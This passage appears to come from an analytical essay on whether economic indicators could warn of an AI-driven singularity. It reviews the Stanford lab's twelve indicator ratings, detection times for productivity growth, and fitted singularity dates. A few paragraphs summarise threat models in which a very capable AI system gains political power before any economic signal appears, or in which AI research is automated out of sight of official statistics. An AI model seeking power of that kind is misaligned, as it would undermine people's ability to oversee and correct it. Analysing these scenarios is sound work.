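The Stanford Digital Economy Lab kept Nordhaus's tests of productivity growth, the capital share and the share of information capital. It dropped the substitution test because timely, consistent estimates of σ are hard to maintain, and the capital-output test because the lab considers the direction of the effect ambiguous. It also dropped the mismeasurement test because regular estimates of growth missing from the official accounts are hard to find, but it plans to add GDP-B later.

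These reasons are reasonable, and none of them concerns the results. Still, the lab kept both tests that Nordhaus scored as positive and only one of the other four. Even with Nordhaus's own data, a scoreboard of those three tests would have looked more favorable to a singularity than his did.

The lab then split the three tests into several indicators and added others, for a total of twelve. It tracks labor productivity as well as TFP, and it measures information capital in three ways. The added indicators are output growth, the 10-year real interest rate, energy consumption, electricity generation and two measures of capital's share along supply chains.

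### How the lab rates an indicator

The rating depends on whether an indicator's recent values would be unusual if it had merely fluctuated around its 2010 level. The lab converts shares to log odds, then fits a straight-line trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997.

Deviations from such a trend tend to persist, which economists call autocorrelation. If capital's share is well above trend this year, it will probably be above trend next year too. The lab therefore models each deviation as partly a carryover from earlier ones and partly a random shock.

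Next, the lab uses the fitted model to generate many artificial histories of the indicator. It refits the trend to each one, because about two decades of data cannot determine a trend exactly. It then simulates values after 2019 that fluctuate around the trend's 2010 level, producing a range of outcomes to compare with the real data.

The lab compares one-year averages, so a single unusual quarter has a limited effect. An average at or below the 20th percentile of the simulated range counts as contradictory evidence. The evidence is neutral between the 20th and 80th percentiles, mild from the 80th to the 95th, and strong from the 95th up.

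Holding the baseline at its 2010 level matters a great deal for an indicator with a trend. Suppose a capital share's trend value was 35 percent in 2010, and the share's log odds have risen by 0.01 a year both before and since. By 2026 the share is 38.7 percent, exactly on trend. Suppose 70 percent of each year's deviation carries over to the next year, and the random shocks have a standard deviation of 0.02. The table shows the approximate cut-offs, leaving out uncertainty about the trend, which would widen the ranges.

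| Rating | Baseline held at 2010 level | Baseline extended to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | 34.5% or less | 38.2% or less |
| Neutral | 34.5% to 35.5% | 38.2% to 39.3% |
| Mild | 35.5% to 36.1% | 39.3% to 39.8% |
| Strong | 36.1% or more | 39.8% or more |
| Rating of a 38.7% share | Strong | Neutral |

This share would have received a strong rating in 2020, more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and would have kept it since without any change in its behavior.

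The lab deliberately held the baseline constant, so an indicator that was falling before 2019 must return to a higher level before it counts as evidence. If the lab extended the downward trend instead, the indicator could earn a strong rating just by no longer falling. The constant baseline makes the test stricter for real interest rates, which fell for decades before 2020.

The lab also counts a persistent upward trend as evidence in itself. Nordhaus's model supports this. In the simulated economy described earlier, the log odds of capital's share rise by 0.026 a year at the start and an average of only 0.029 a year over the first three decades. A test that detected only departures from trend could miss most of that period. But the lab's method gives the same rating to any other slow trend, including one caused by rising markups or by firms employing more programmers.

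### Capital's share along the supply chain

An industry can pay little to its own workers and still depend on a lot of labor elsewhere. The lab's network-adjusted private capital share accounts for this by measuring the part of each dollar spent on a product that eventually becomes income for private capital, whether at the company that sells it, its suppliers or their suppliers.

Suppose an economy has two industries that buy from each other. The table shows where each dollar of their sales goes.

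| | Electronics | Machinery |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of capital | 30 cents | 30 cents |
| Workers | 20 cents | 50 cents |
| Purchases from the other industry | 50 cents | 20 cents |
| Capital's share of the industry's own income | 60% | 37.5% |
| Network-adjusted capital share | 50% | 40% |

The last row comes from two equations. If e and m are the network-adjusted shares for electronics and machinery, then

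e = 0.30 + 0.50m

m = 0.30 + 0.20e

The solution is e = 0.50 and m = 0.40. Half of every dollar spent on electronics still goes to workers because the sector, though it looks highly automated on its own, buys machines from an industry that employs many people.

A network-adjusted share of 100 percent would mean that nobody along the chain earned wages, and that machines could reproduce themselves without people. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that a fully automated economy could double in about a year with current production methods, if it concentrated on the industries most important for reproducing its own capital. The estimate is based on US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others.

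A self-reproducing group of industries might be small at first. If it earned 1 percent of national income and all of that went to capital, the national capital share would be only about half a percentage point higher than if the group paid workers the same share of its income as other firms do. The lab therefore tracks electronics manufacturing separately, along with the highest network-adjusted capital share in any industry.

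Like the national capital share, these measures have the weakness of counting profits as capital income. If a shortage lets a chip maker double its margins, the network-adjusted share for electronics rises even though the work still requires as many people. Much of the supply chain for American electronics is abroad, so calculating the share from US data also requires assumptions about how foreign suppliers divide their income between labor and capital.

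### The twelve ratings

The table lists the ratings as of July 1, 2026, with the lab's comments in shortened form.

| Indicator | Rating | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Capital share of income | Strong | Upward trend continues |
| Software and research as a share of private nonresidential fixed assets | Strong | Upward trend continues |
| Information-processing equipment as a share of private nonresidential equipment | Mild | Back to its early-2000s level |
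| Software as a share of software and research | Mild | Recovered since the pandemic and rising |
| 10-year real interest rate | Mild | High, but not decisively outside its past range |
| Growth of electricity generation | Mild | Slightly above its historical average |
| Output growth | Neutral | Near its historical average |
| TFP growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Labor productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
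| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Neutral | Flat or slightly falling |
| Highest network-adjusted capital share | Neutral | Flat and below its earlier peak |
| Growth of primary energy consumption | Neutral | Near its historical average |

The lab rated no indicator contradictory and saw no decisive evidence of transformation. Results on the three tests that both scoreboards share have hardly changed since Nordhaus scored them in 2017. The two that the lab rated strong were already positive then, and productivity growth still does not support a singularity.

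The July count was one higher than in June, when the Stanford Digital Economy Lab still rated the real interest rate as neutral. The lab's comment on the interest rate was the same in both months, which suggests the rate had only just crossed the 80th percentile. The lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), a research note revised in August, reports two strong, three mild and seven neutral ratings for both May and June.

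The rapid GDP growth in the third quarter of 2026 would probably not change the rating for output, because growth over the latest four quarters was ordinary. Growth rates also fluctuate so much that only a large change gets a high rating. For example, if one-year productivity growth has a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points, it must exceed its baseline by about 1 point to rate as mild and about 2 points to rate as strong.

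The two energy indicators are based on the idea that rapid automation would require a lot of power even if machines became more efficient. Data centers can visibly affect electricity use long before they affect total output. If they used 5 percent of all electricity and their consumption grew by 20 percent a year, they would add 1 percentage point to annual growth in electricity use.

But this would show only that the data centers were running, not that their work had made the economy more productive. Electric cars and heat pumps also raise electricity use, but they replace gasoline and heating fuel, so total energy consumption may not rise. That would produce the pattern in the July ratings, where electricity was slightly up and total energy was near its average.

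### How many high ratings chance would produce

The lab set the cut-offs so that an indicator that only fluctuated around its 2010 level would still rate as mild or strong 20 percent of the time. Twelve such indicators would average 2.4 mild or strong ratings. The lab reported six in July. If the indicators were independent, six or more would occur by chance about 2 percent of the time.

For the five in June, the corresponding figure is 7 percent. So a small rise in one interest rate made the whole scoreboard look much less like chance.

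However, the indicators are not independent. TFP and labor productivity tend to rise with output, electricity generation uses a large part of primary energy, and spending on software raises both the measured capital share and the share of software and research in the capital stock. To see how much this matters, suppose the indicators form groups of equal size whose members always move together.

| Relationship among the indicators | Probability of six or more mild or strong ratings |
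|---|---|
| All twelve independent | 2% |
| Six groups of two | 10% |
| Four groups of three | 18% |

Real indicators overlap only partly, so the true probability is probably between these extremes. A probability as high as 18 percent would make six high ratings much less surprising, but it would not show that chance explains them.

These calculations also assume that the old trends stopped in 2010, but the lab notes in its comments that both strong indicators continued their historical rise. Their high ratings were therefore likely with or without AI. Of the other ten indicators, four are mild and none is strong. If those ten were independent, at least four would be rated mild or strong by chance about 12 percent of the time, and more often if they tended to move together. In June, three of the ten had such ratings, and the chance of at least three under the same assumption is 32 percent.

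Two of the mild ratings also have possible explanations other than a transformation. Most of the rise in real interest rates came before the excitement about generative AI, and higher computer prices can raise the equipment share.

The July ratings may not be due to chance alone, but they do not show that AI is the cause. The lab could learn more from a second published rating for each indicator, measured against a baseline that continues the indicator's old trend. An indicator rated strong on both would have risen above its 2010 level and also accelerated, so its old trend alone could not explain the rise.

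### Other evidence from the 2020s

Economists at the Federal Reserve reached a similar conclusion without scoring a set of tests. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reviewed data on investment, adoption, prices, jobs and productivity, mostly in June 2026. They found that data-center investment had risen steeply and AI use had grown rapidly, although most firms still used AI lightly or not at all. The effects on employment and productivity appeared small. They attributed the recent pickup in productivity mainly to developments that began before generative AI spread. Their review and the tracker draw on much of the same official data, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

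*Equations of Motion for an Economy* (2026) uses a different growth model to test whether new capital is becoming more productive per dollar, rather than just cheaper. It fits the model to US industry data from 1998 to 2023 and, for manufacturing and finance, to a 75-year series. In those two industries, it finds no such improvement in any postwar wave of technology, including computers and the internet. For eight other industries, 25 years of data were not enough to tell.

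Computers may have shown no effect partly because quality adjustment counts a better computer as more capital. Still, the test could detect a change much smaller than a singularity. If new capital became 1 percent more productive each year from 2027, the model's growth rate in 2050 would be 2.4 percent instead of 1.5 percent, and the official annual data would show an upward curve that they have not shown before.

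AI could also affect some workers without moving any of the twelve indicators. The Stanford lab tracks employment separately, using records from the payroll company ADP for about 25,000 firms. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by 3.8 percent a year since November 2022, while employment in the least exposed has grown by 2.0 percent a year. Across all ages, however, employment in the most exposed occupations grew by 1.1 percent a year.

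Workers aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4 percent of employment in these firms. Even if all of them had worked in the shrinking occupations, their losses would have lowered total employment by less than 0.3 percent a year. The cause is disputed. The lab's research note cites a study by Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler, who also found that the junior share of hiring had declined in jobs exposed to AI, but concluded that exposure to remote work could explain it.

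## How much warning the tests can give

Neither scoreboard shows a singularity beginning, which is reassuring only if the tests would detect one well in advance. Nordhaus expected that they would. He wrote in the 2017 revision that the disappearance of labor's share of income is far off and "will flash warning signals", so people will have time to think about how to organize such a society. Critics reply that growth could take off as soon as machines reach some threshold of ability, without any trace in earlier economic data.

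### Gradual substitution or a threshold

Nordhaus's expectation depends on his growth model, in which growth becomes extreme only once capital's share of income is large. In the model, that share rises slowly because machines improve at a constant rate and remain imperfect substitutes for people, so a long, visible rise must come before extreme growth.

A commenter in an online discussion of Nordhaus's paper assumes a different mechanism, in which machines start to improve their own intelligence only after they cross a threshold. Below it, they are ordinary tools with ordinary effects on output, which is all that economic statistics measure. The approach of the threshold is therefore "almost by definition invisible in present data".

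This conclusion follows only if machines just below the threshold are worth little more than earlier ones. That is doubtful, because a system that can almost do AI research can probably do a lot of other paid work. But the critics' argument can hold even if such machines raise growth slightly, because economists could take decades to notice an increase of half a percentage point.

Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, makes a related argument about a different event, the "point of no return" at which people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks of AI. This event and faster growth would both result from new AI abilities, but perhaps from different ones and after different delays. The whole economy would speed up only after machines became cheaper than the workers they replace and firms designed products and built factories. But a single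 very capable system might gain political power even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. So the point of no return could come before growth rises, although Kokotajlo accepts that it could also come years later.

This argument shows that the tests could give good warning of faster growth and still be too late for another purpose, not that they would miss an economic singularity.

Prices help estimate the delay between a new ability and its economic effect. Kokotajlo imagines a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought, too much for any firm to use it in place of a worker who costs $50 an hour. If the price fell 13-fold a year, as the price of reaching a given benchmark score has recently, it would reach $50 in about two years. If it fell by 35 percent a year, like the cost of a standard computation, it would reach $50 in about 12 years. The productivity tests would show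 little in the meantime.

Kokotajlo uses European colonialism as a historical precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output did not pick up strongly until around 1850. In the discussion of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, a reader objected that an acceleration was already under way by 1700. World population growth had doubled from 0.09 to 0.18 percent a year, then rose to 0.41 percent between 1700 and 1820. The reader also recommended using data for individual countries. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, but thought most of the argument still held. Only historians could detect a rise of 0.09 percentage points, however.

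### Warning time when machines improve faster

Even without a threshold, the length of the warning depends on how fast machines improve. In the baseline simulation, if machines improve by 10 percent a year and people save 24 percent of output, capital's share takes 61 years to rise from 30 to 80 percent. If machines improve by 50 percent a year and their number grows by 3 percent, the log odds of the share rise by 0.2 × (0.50 + 0.03) = 0.106 a year, and the same rise takes 21 years. If saving is instead fixed at 24 percent of output, capital accumulates faster and faster, and the rise takes about 15 years.

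Faster improvement also makes the 80 percent mark misleading. With constant labor, output growth equals capital's share times the growth of effective capital. If effective capital grows by 53 percent a year, output growth passes 20 percent when the share reaches 20/53, or 38 percent. In the version with fixed saving, this happens in less than two and a half years, at a share of about 36 percent. By the time the share reaches 80 percent, output is growing by about 110 percent a year.

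That economy starts out growing by 16 percent a year because fast-improving machines earn 30 percent of its income. In a more realistic case, information capital initially earns 5 percent of income and has been improving by 10 percent a year when the pace suddenly increases. The rates in the table compound continuously, so an improvement of 100 percent a year makes a machine about 2.7 times as capable after one year. The number of machines grows by 3 percent a year throughout, and faster accumulation would shorten the times.

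| Improvement in machines | Immediate rise in output growth | Years until growth passes 20% | Information capital's share of income then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% a year | 2.0 points | 23 | 38% |
| 100% a year | 4.5 points | 7 | 19% |
| 200% a year | 9.5 points | 2 | 10% |

None of Nordhaus's six tests measures this pace directly. An economist who extends the share's rise in a straight line assumes that the pace will stay the same.

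A smaller starting share gives more time, but most of that time passes before anyone can see the change. If information capital starts at 0.5 percent of income and improves by 100 percent a year, it adds only about half a percentage point to growth at first. It takes 11 years to reach 5 percent of income, and growth then takes another seven years to pass 20 percent, as before.

### How long a rise in growth takes to detect

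Productivity growth fluctuates so much from quarter to quarter that economists need many quarters to detect a small change. The usual calculation compares the average of n quarters with a known earlier average. If the standard deviation of quarterly growth is s and trend growth rises by d, the number of quarters needed is

n = (2.49 × s/d)²

The factor 2.49 is the sum of 1.65, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and 0.84, which gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise. The calculation assumes that each quarter's fluctuation is independent of the last.

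Kahn and Rich (2003), in *Tracking the New Economy*, put the standard deviation of annualized quarterly growth since the Second World War at 3.9 percentage points. The table also shows the result for a standard deviation of 3 points, which would suit a calmer period.

| Rise in trend growth | Time to detect, standard deviation of 3 points | Time to detect, standard deviation of 3.9 points |
|---|---|---|
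| 1 point | 14 years | 24 years |
| 2 points | 3.5 years | 6 years |
| 5 points | 3 quarters | 4 quarters |
| 10 points | 1 quarter | 1 quarter |

Doubling the size of the rise cuts the time needed to detect it to a quarter. The tests are therefore poor at detecting another boom like that of the 1990s but would soon detect growth close to Nordhaus's threshold.

The recent pickup in productivity growth is in the range where the tests perform poorly. From the start of 2023 to the middle of 2026, business-sector productivity growth was one percentage point above its 2005–2022 average. Over 14 quarters, chance alone would produce a pickup at least this large about 11 percent of the time if the standard deviation is 3, and 17 percent of the time if it is 3.9.

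If growth rises gradually, economists have to detect an upward trend. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth rises by about 0.14 percentage points a year for the first three decades. If quarterly growth has a standard deviation of 3 points, economists could detect this trend after about 20 years by fitting a line to the data. Growth in the simulation passes 20 percent after about 55 years, so the test would give roughly 35 years of warning.

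The sudden increases in the earlier table leave less time for warning. With a standard deviation of 3 and five weeks allowed for publication, the productivity test would give about 19 years of warning if machines improved by 50 percent a year, six and a half years at 100 percent, and a year and a half at 200 percent.

Repeated testing makes false alarms much more likely. An economist who tests every three quarters for 20 years, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm each time, has about a three in four chance of at least one. Reducing the risk to 0.1 percent per test nearly solves this problem, but then a rise of 5 points takes six quarters to detect instead of three, and a rise of 1 point takes 35 years.

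Ordinary revisions delay detection only slightly. If they add an independent error of 0.75 points to each quarter, the detection time for a one-point rise increases from about 14 years to 15. Revisions that shift several years of data in the same direction are a bigger problem, because averaging doesn't remove them. In March 2026, for example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised hours worked back at least five years in every major sector.

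### How forecasters recognized the 1990s boom

These problems combined during the boom of the 1990s. Economists now date the acceleration in US productivity to the middle of the decade. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collects the forecasts of long-run growth that official and private economists published at the start of each year.

| Forecaster | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 |
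|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.8% | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| Council of Economic Advisers | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 1.7% | 2.4% | 2.5% |

The private forecasters became slightly more pessimistic just as the boom began. All three forecasts jumped in 2000, four or five years after the acceleration started and only about four years before it ended.

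Forecasters were slow mainly because the early data were wrong. In January 1997, official figures implied that productivity had grown by only 0.7 percent in 1996. That estimate rose to 1.3 percent a year later and to 2.5 percent by January 1999. The figures available in 1997 showed a slowdown, so nobody could have found the acceleration in them.

An accounting change then raised the forecasts further. In late 1999 the Bureau of Economic Analysis revised its methods, which added 0.4 points a year to measured GDP growth for 1987–1994 and 0.2 points for 1995–1998. The change raised measured growth more before the boom than during it, so it was not evidence of an acceleration. Yet private forecasters said it raised their estimates of long-run growth by about 0.2 points, more than a quarter of the total increase in those estimates between early 1999 and early 2000.

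Edge and colleagues found that a simple rule reproduces the forecasts well. Each year, forecasters in effect move their estimate of trend growth 11.5 percent of the way toward the latest growth rate. The rule is sensible when most fluctuations are temporary, but it takes about six years to absorb half of a lasting change. If growth jumped from 2 to 20 percent, the rule would put the trend at 4.1 percent after one year. Economists would surely abandon it after such a jump, but they might keep it through the first, smaller increases.

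The slowdown of the 1970s took just as long to recognize. Productivity growth fell around 1973, but the Council of Economic Advisers lowered its trend estimate gradually, from 2.8 percent in 1970 to 2.4 percent in 1974, 2.1 percent in 1977 and 1.5 percent in 1979.

Using several data series can reveal a change in growth sooner. Kahn and Rich combined productivity with hourly pay and consumption per hour worked, both adjusted for inflation. Growth theory implies that all three share a long-run trend, while many of their temporary fluctuations differ. Their model, like the San Francisco Fed's, estimates the probability of a high-growth regime. The three series together could establish that the regime had changed in the 1990s, which productivity data alone could not do.

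In *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, Kahn and Rich found that the model, using only the data available at each date, would have given a preliminary signal within a year of the change in productivity growth and a conclusive one within two. These short delays depend partly on dating the change to 1997. Other economists date it to 1995 or 1996, which would put the conclusive signal, in 1999, three or four years after the change. Kahn and Rich also tried adding share prices, which should respond quickly to news about growth, but found them too volatile to help.

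The same model later gave a warning that Kahn and Rich wrongly dismissed. From mid-2005, it showed a rising probability that productivity had returned to slow growth, because hourly pay was growing slowly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics then revised its pay figures upward, and by November 2006 the probability was below 5 percent. Kahn and Rich called the episode a "false alarm" and expected trend growth of nearly 3 percent to continue, but the slowdown had begun. *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?* (Murray 2017) reports that average productivity growth was 1.9 percentage points lower from 2004 to 2015 than from 1995 to 2004.

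*The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth* (2016), a research paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, notes that economists held very different views of long-run growth within a short time. It concludes that the trend changes often, is hard to identify as it happens, or both.

Models built for ordinary booms can also underestimate growth during a takeoff. The high-growth regime in Kahn and Rich's model is 2.9 percent a year. In a takeoff, the model would soon assign that regime a probability close to 1, but it would still forecast long-run growth of about 2.9 percent.

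### False alarms and misses

Random fluctuations eventually average out, but some errors do not. A test can be positive for years for reasons unrelated to a singularity, or stay negative while the conditions for one develop.

| Error | Cause | Tests affected | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Investment bubble | Productivity growth, information capital's share | Telecommunications in the late 1990s |
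| False alarm | Market power | Capital's share of income | Higher markups in the US since 1980 |
| False alarm | Accounting change | Capital's share, information capital's share | Counting software as investment since 1999 |
| Miss | Automation confined to AI research | All six | A laboratory uses its best model only to build the next |
| Miss | Slow complements | Productivity growth | AI designs drugs quickly, but trials still take years |

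An investment bubble is the most likely false alarm at present, because data-center spending is already adding to GDP growth, including the 4.3 percent now reported for the third quarter of 2026. That false alarm would end on its own, since the spending stops adding to growth once it stops rising. Market power, another possible source of false alarms, does not have to reverse, so it can raise capital's share of income for decades.

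Accounting changes are easier to handle because statisticians usually also revise earlier years. But comparing figures from different editions can mislead. An economist in 2000 who compared the old growth rate for the early 1990s with the new one for the late 1990s would have found 0.2 percentage points of acceleration that came only from the change in method.

Of the developments the tests can miss, automation confined to AI research is the hardest to correct for. Suppose a laboratory spends $5 billion a year running AI systems that do its researchers' work. Because the national accounts value research at cost, they record $5 billion whether the systems make the next model twice or 20 times as capable. If the laboratory doesn't sell the model, no other firm's productivity changes either. Kokotajlo suggests that rival governments might keep their best AI off the market.

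In another of Kokotajlo's scenarios, research tools improve so fast that much better ones exist before firms have put the earlier ones to use. World growth then jumps from 3 to 300 percent a year without a period at around 30 percent. But the slow construction of factories, which hides the new abilities from the economic data, would also slow the takeoff. Growth could skip the intermediate stage only if the later tools also led to a much faster way to build things.

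Slow complements are inputs that AI needs but can't speed up. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* describes the view that governments will keep AI from bringing innovations to fields such as housing and medicine. Suppose a new drug takes two years to design and eight years to test. If AI cuts the design time by 90 percent, the total falls by only 18 percent, from 10 years to 8.2.

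A negative result from the productivity test is correct in such a case, because growth has not accelerated, but the test misses the backlog of work that AI could do and isn't yet doing. Suppose AI could do half the work in industries that employ 20 percent of the workforce, but regulation prevents it. If governments lifted the restrictions and the displaced workers found equally productive jobs within two years, output would rise by about 10 percent, or 5 points a year. The test would detect this within three or four quarters, but it could give a false alarm, because the one-time gain would look like the start of a takeoff.

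### Singularity dates from fitted curves

Some researchers have looked for warning in much longer records, by fitting a curve that reaches infinity and reading off the date. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to about two thousand years of estimates of world population:

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The denominator reaches zero on November 13, 2026. That date has passed, and the world has about 8 billion people.

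The curve results from the kind of feedback that Kendiukhov describes for machine intelligence. The growth rate rises in proportion to population, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The growth rate may rise this way because more people produce more inventions, which allow the Earth to support more people.

| Year | Population on the curve | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3 billion |
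| 1974 | 3.5 billion | 4 billion |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5 billion |
| 1999 | 6.6 billion | 6 billion |
| 2022 | 37 billion | 8 billion |

The forecast failed because the population growth rate stopped rising as the population grew. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) puts the peak growth rate at 2.1 percent a year, around 1970. As people became richer, they had fewer children, so better technology no longer led to faster population growth.

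Total population stayed fairly close to the curve for decades after that feedback ended. Between 1987 and 1999, population grew by about 1.5 percent a year, half the rate on the curve, but the total in 1999 was only about 10 percent below the curve. The failure was visible in growth rates much earlier than in the total.

Johansen and Sornette fitted similar curves to population, world output and share prices, and put the singularity at 2052, give or take ten years. They interpret the date as the time of an abrupt change in how population and the economy grow, and don't expect anything to become infinite. They think the transition may already have begun.

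Johansen and Sornette's date for the singularity depends heavily on the method. The simplest fit to population gives 2078, and similar fits to two American share indexes give 2067 and 2068. They explain that many different curves fit the data almost equally well. They narrowed the range by adding oscillations that become faster as the singularity approaches, but extra terms can improve the fit to past data without improving the forecast.

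On a curve with an exponent of one, the time left is one divided by the current growth rate. Growth of 2 percent a year implies a singularity in 50 years, and growth of 3 percent implies one in 33. If growth stays at 3 percent for a decade, the same calculation will still put the singularity 33 years away. The date therefore adds little to the current growth rate except the assumption that growth will keep accelerating, which Nordhaus's tests are meant to check.

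David Roodman's model of world output over the past ten thousand years includes random shocks, so it gives a range of dates. According to Kokotajlo, the median is 2047. A commenter on *Are we approaching the singularity?* objected that the model ignores how long slow periods tend to last. Given some 40 years of relative stagnation, the commenter would add at least 20 to 40 years to the median, which moves it to between 2067 and 2087. The commenter also thought that population growth may have driven the past acceleration. In that case, Roodman's curve could fail for the same reason as von Foerster's, unless machines take over the inventing that additional people once did.
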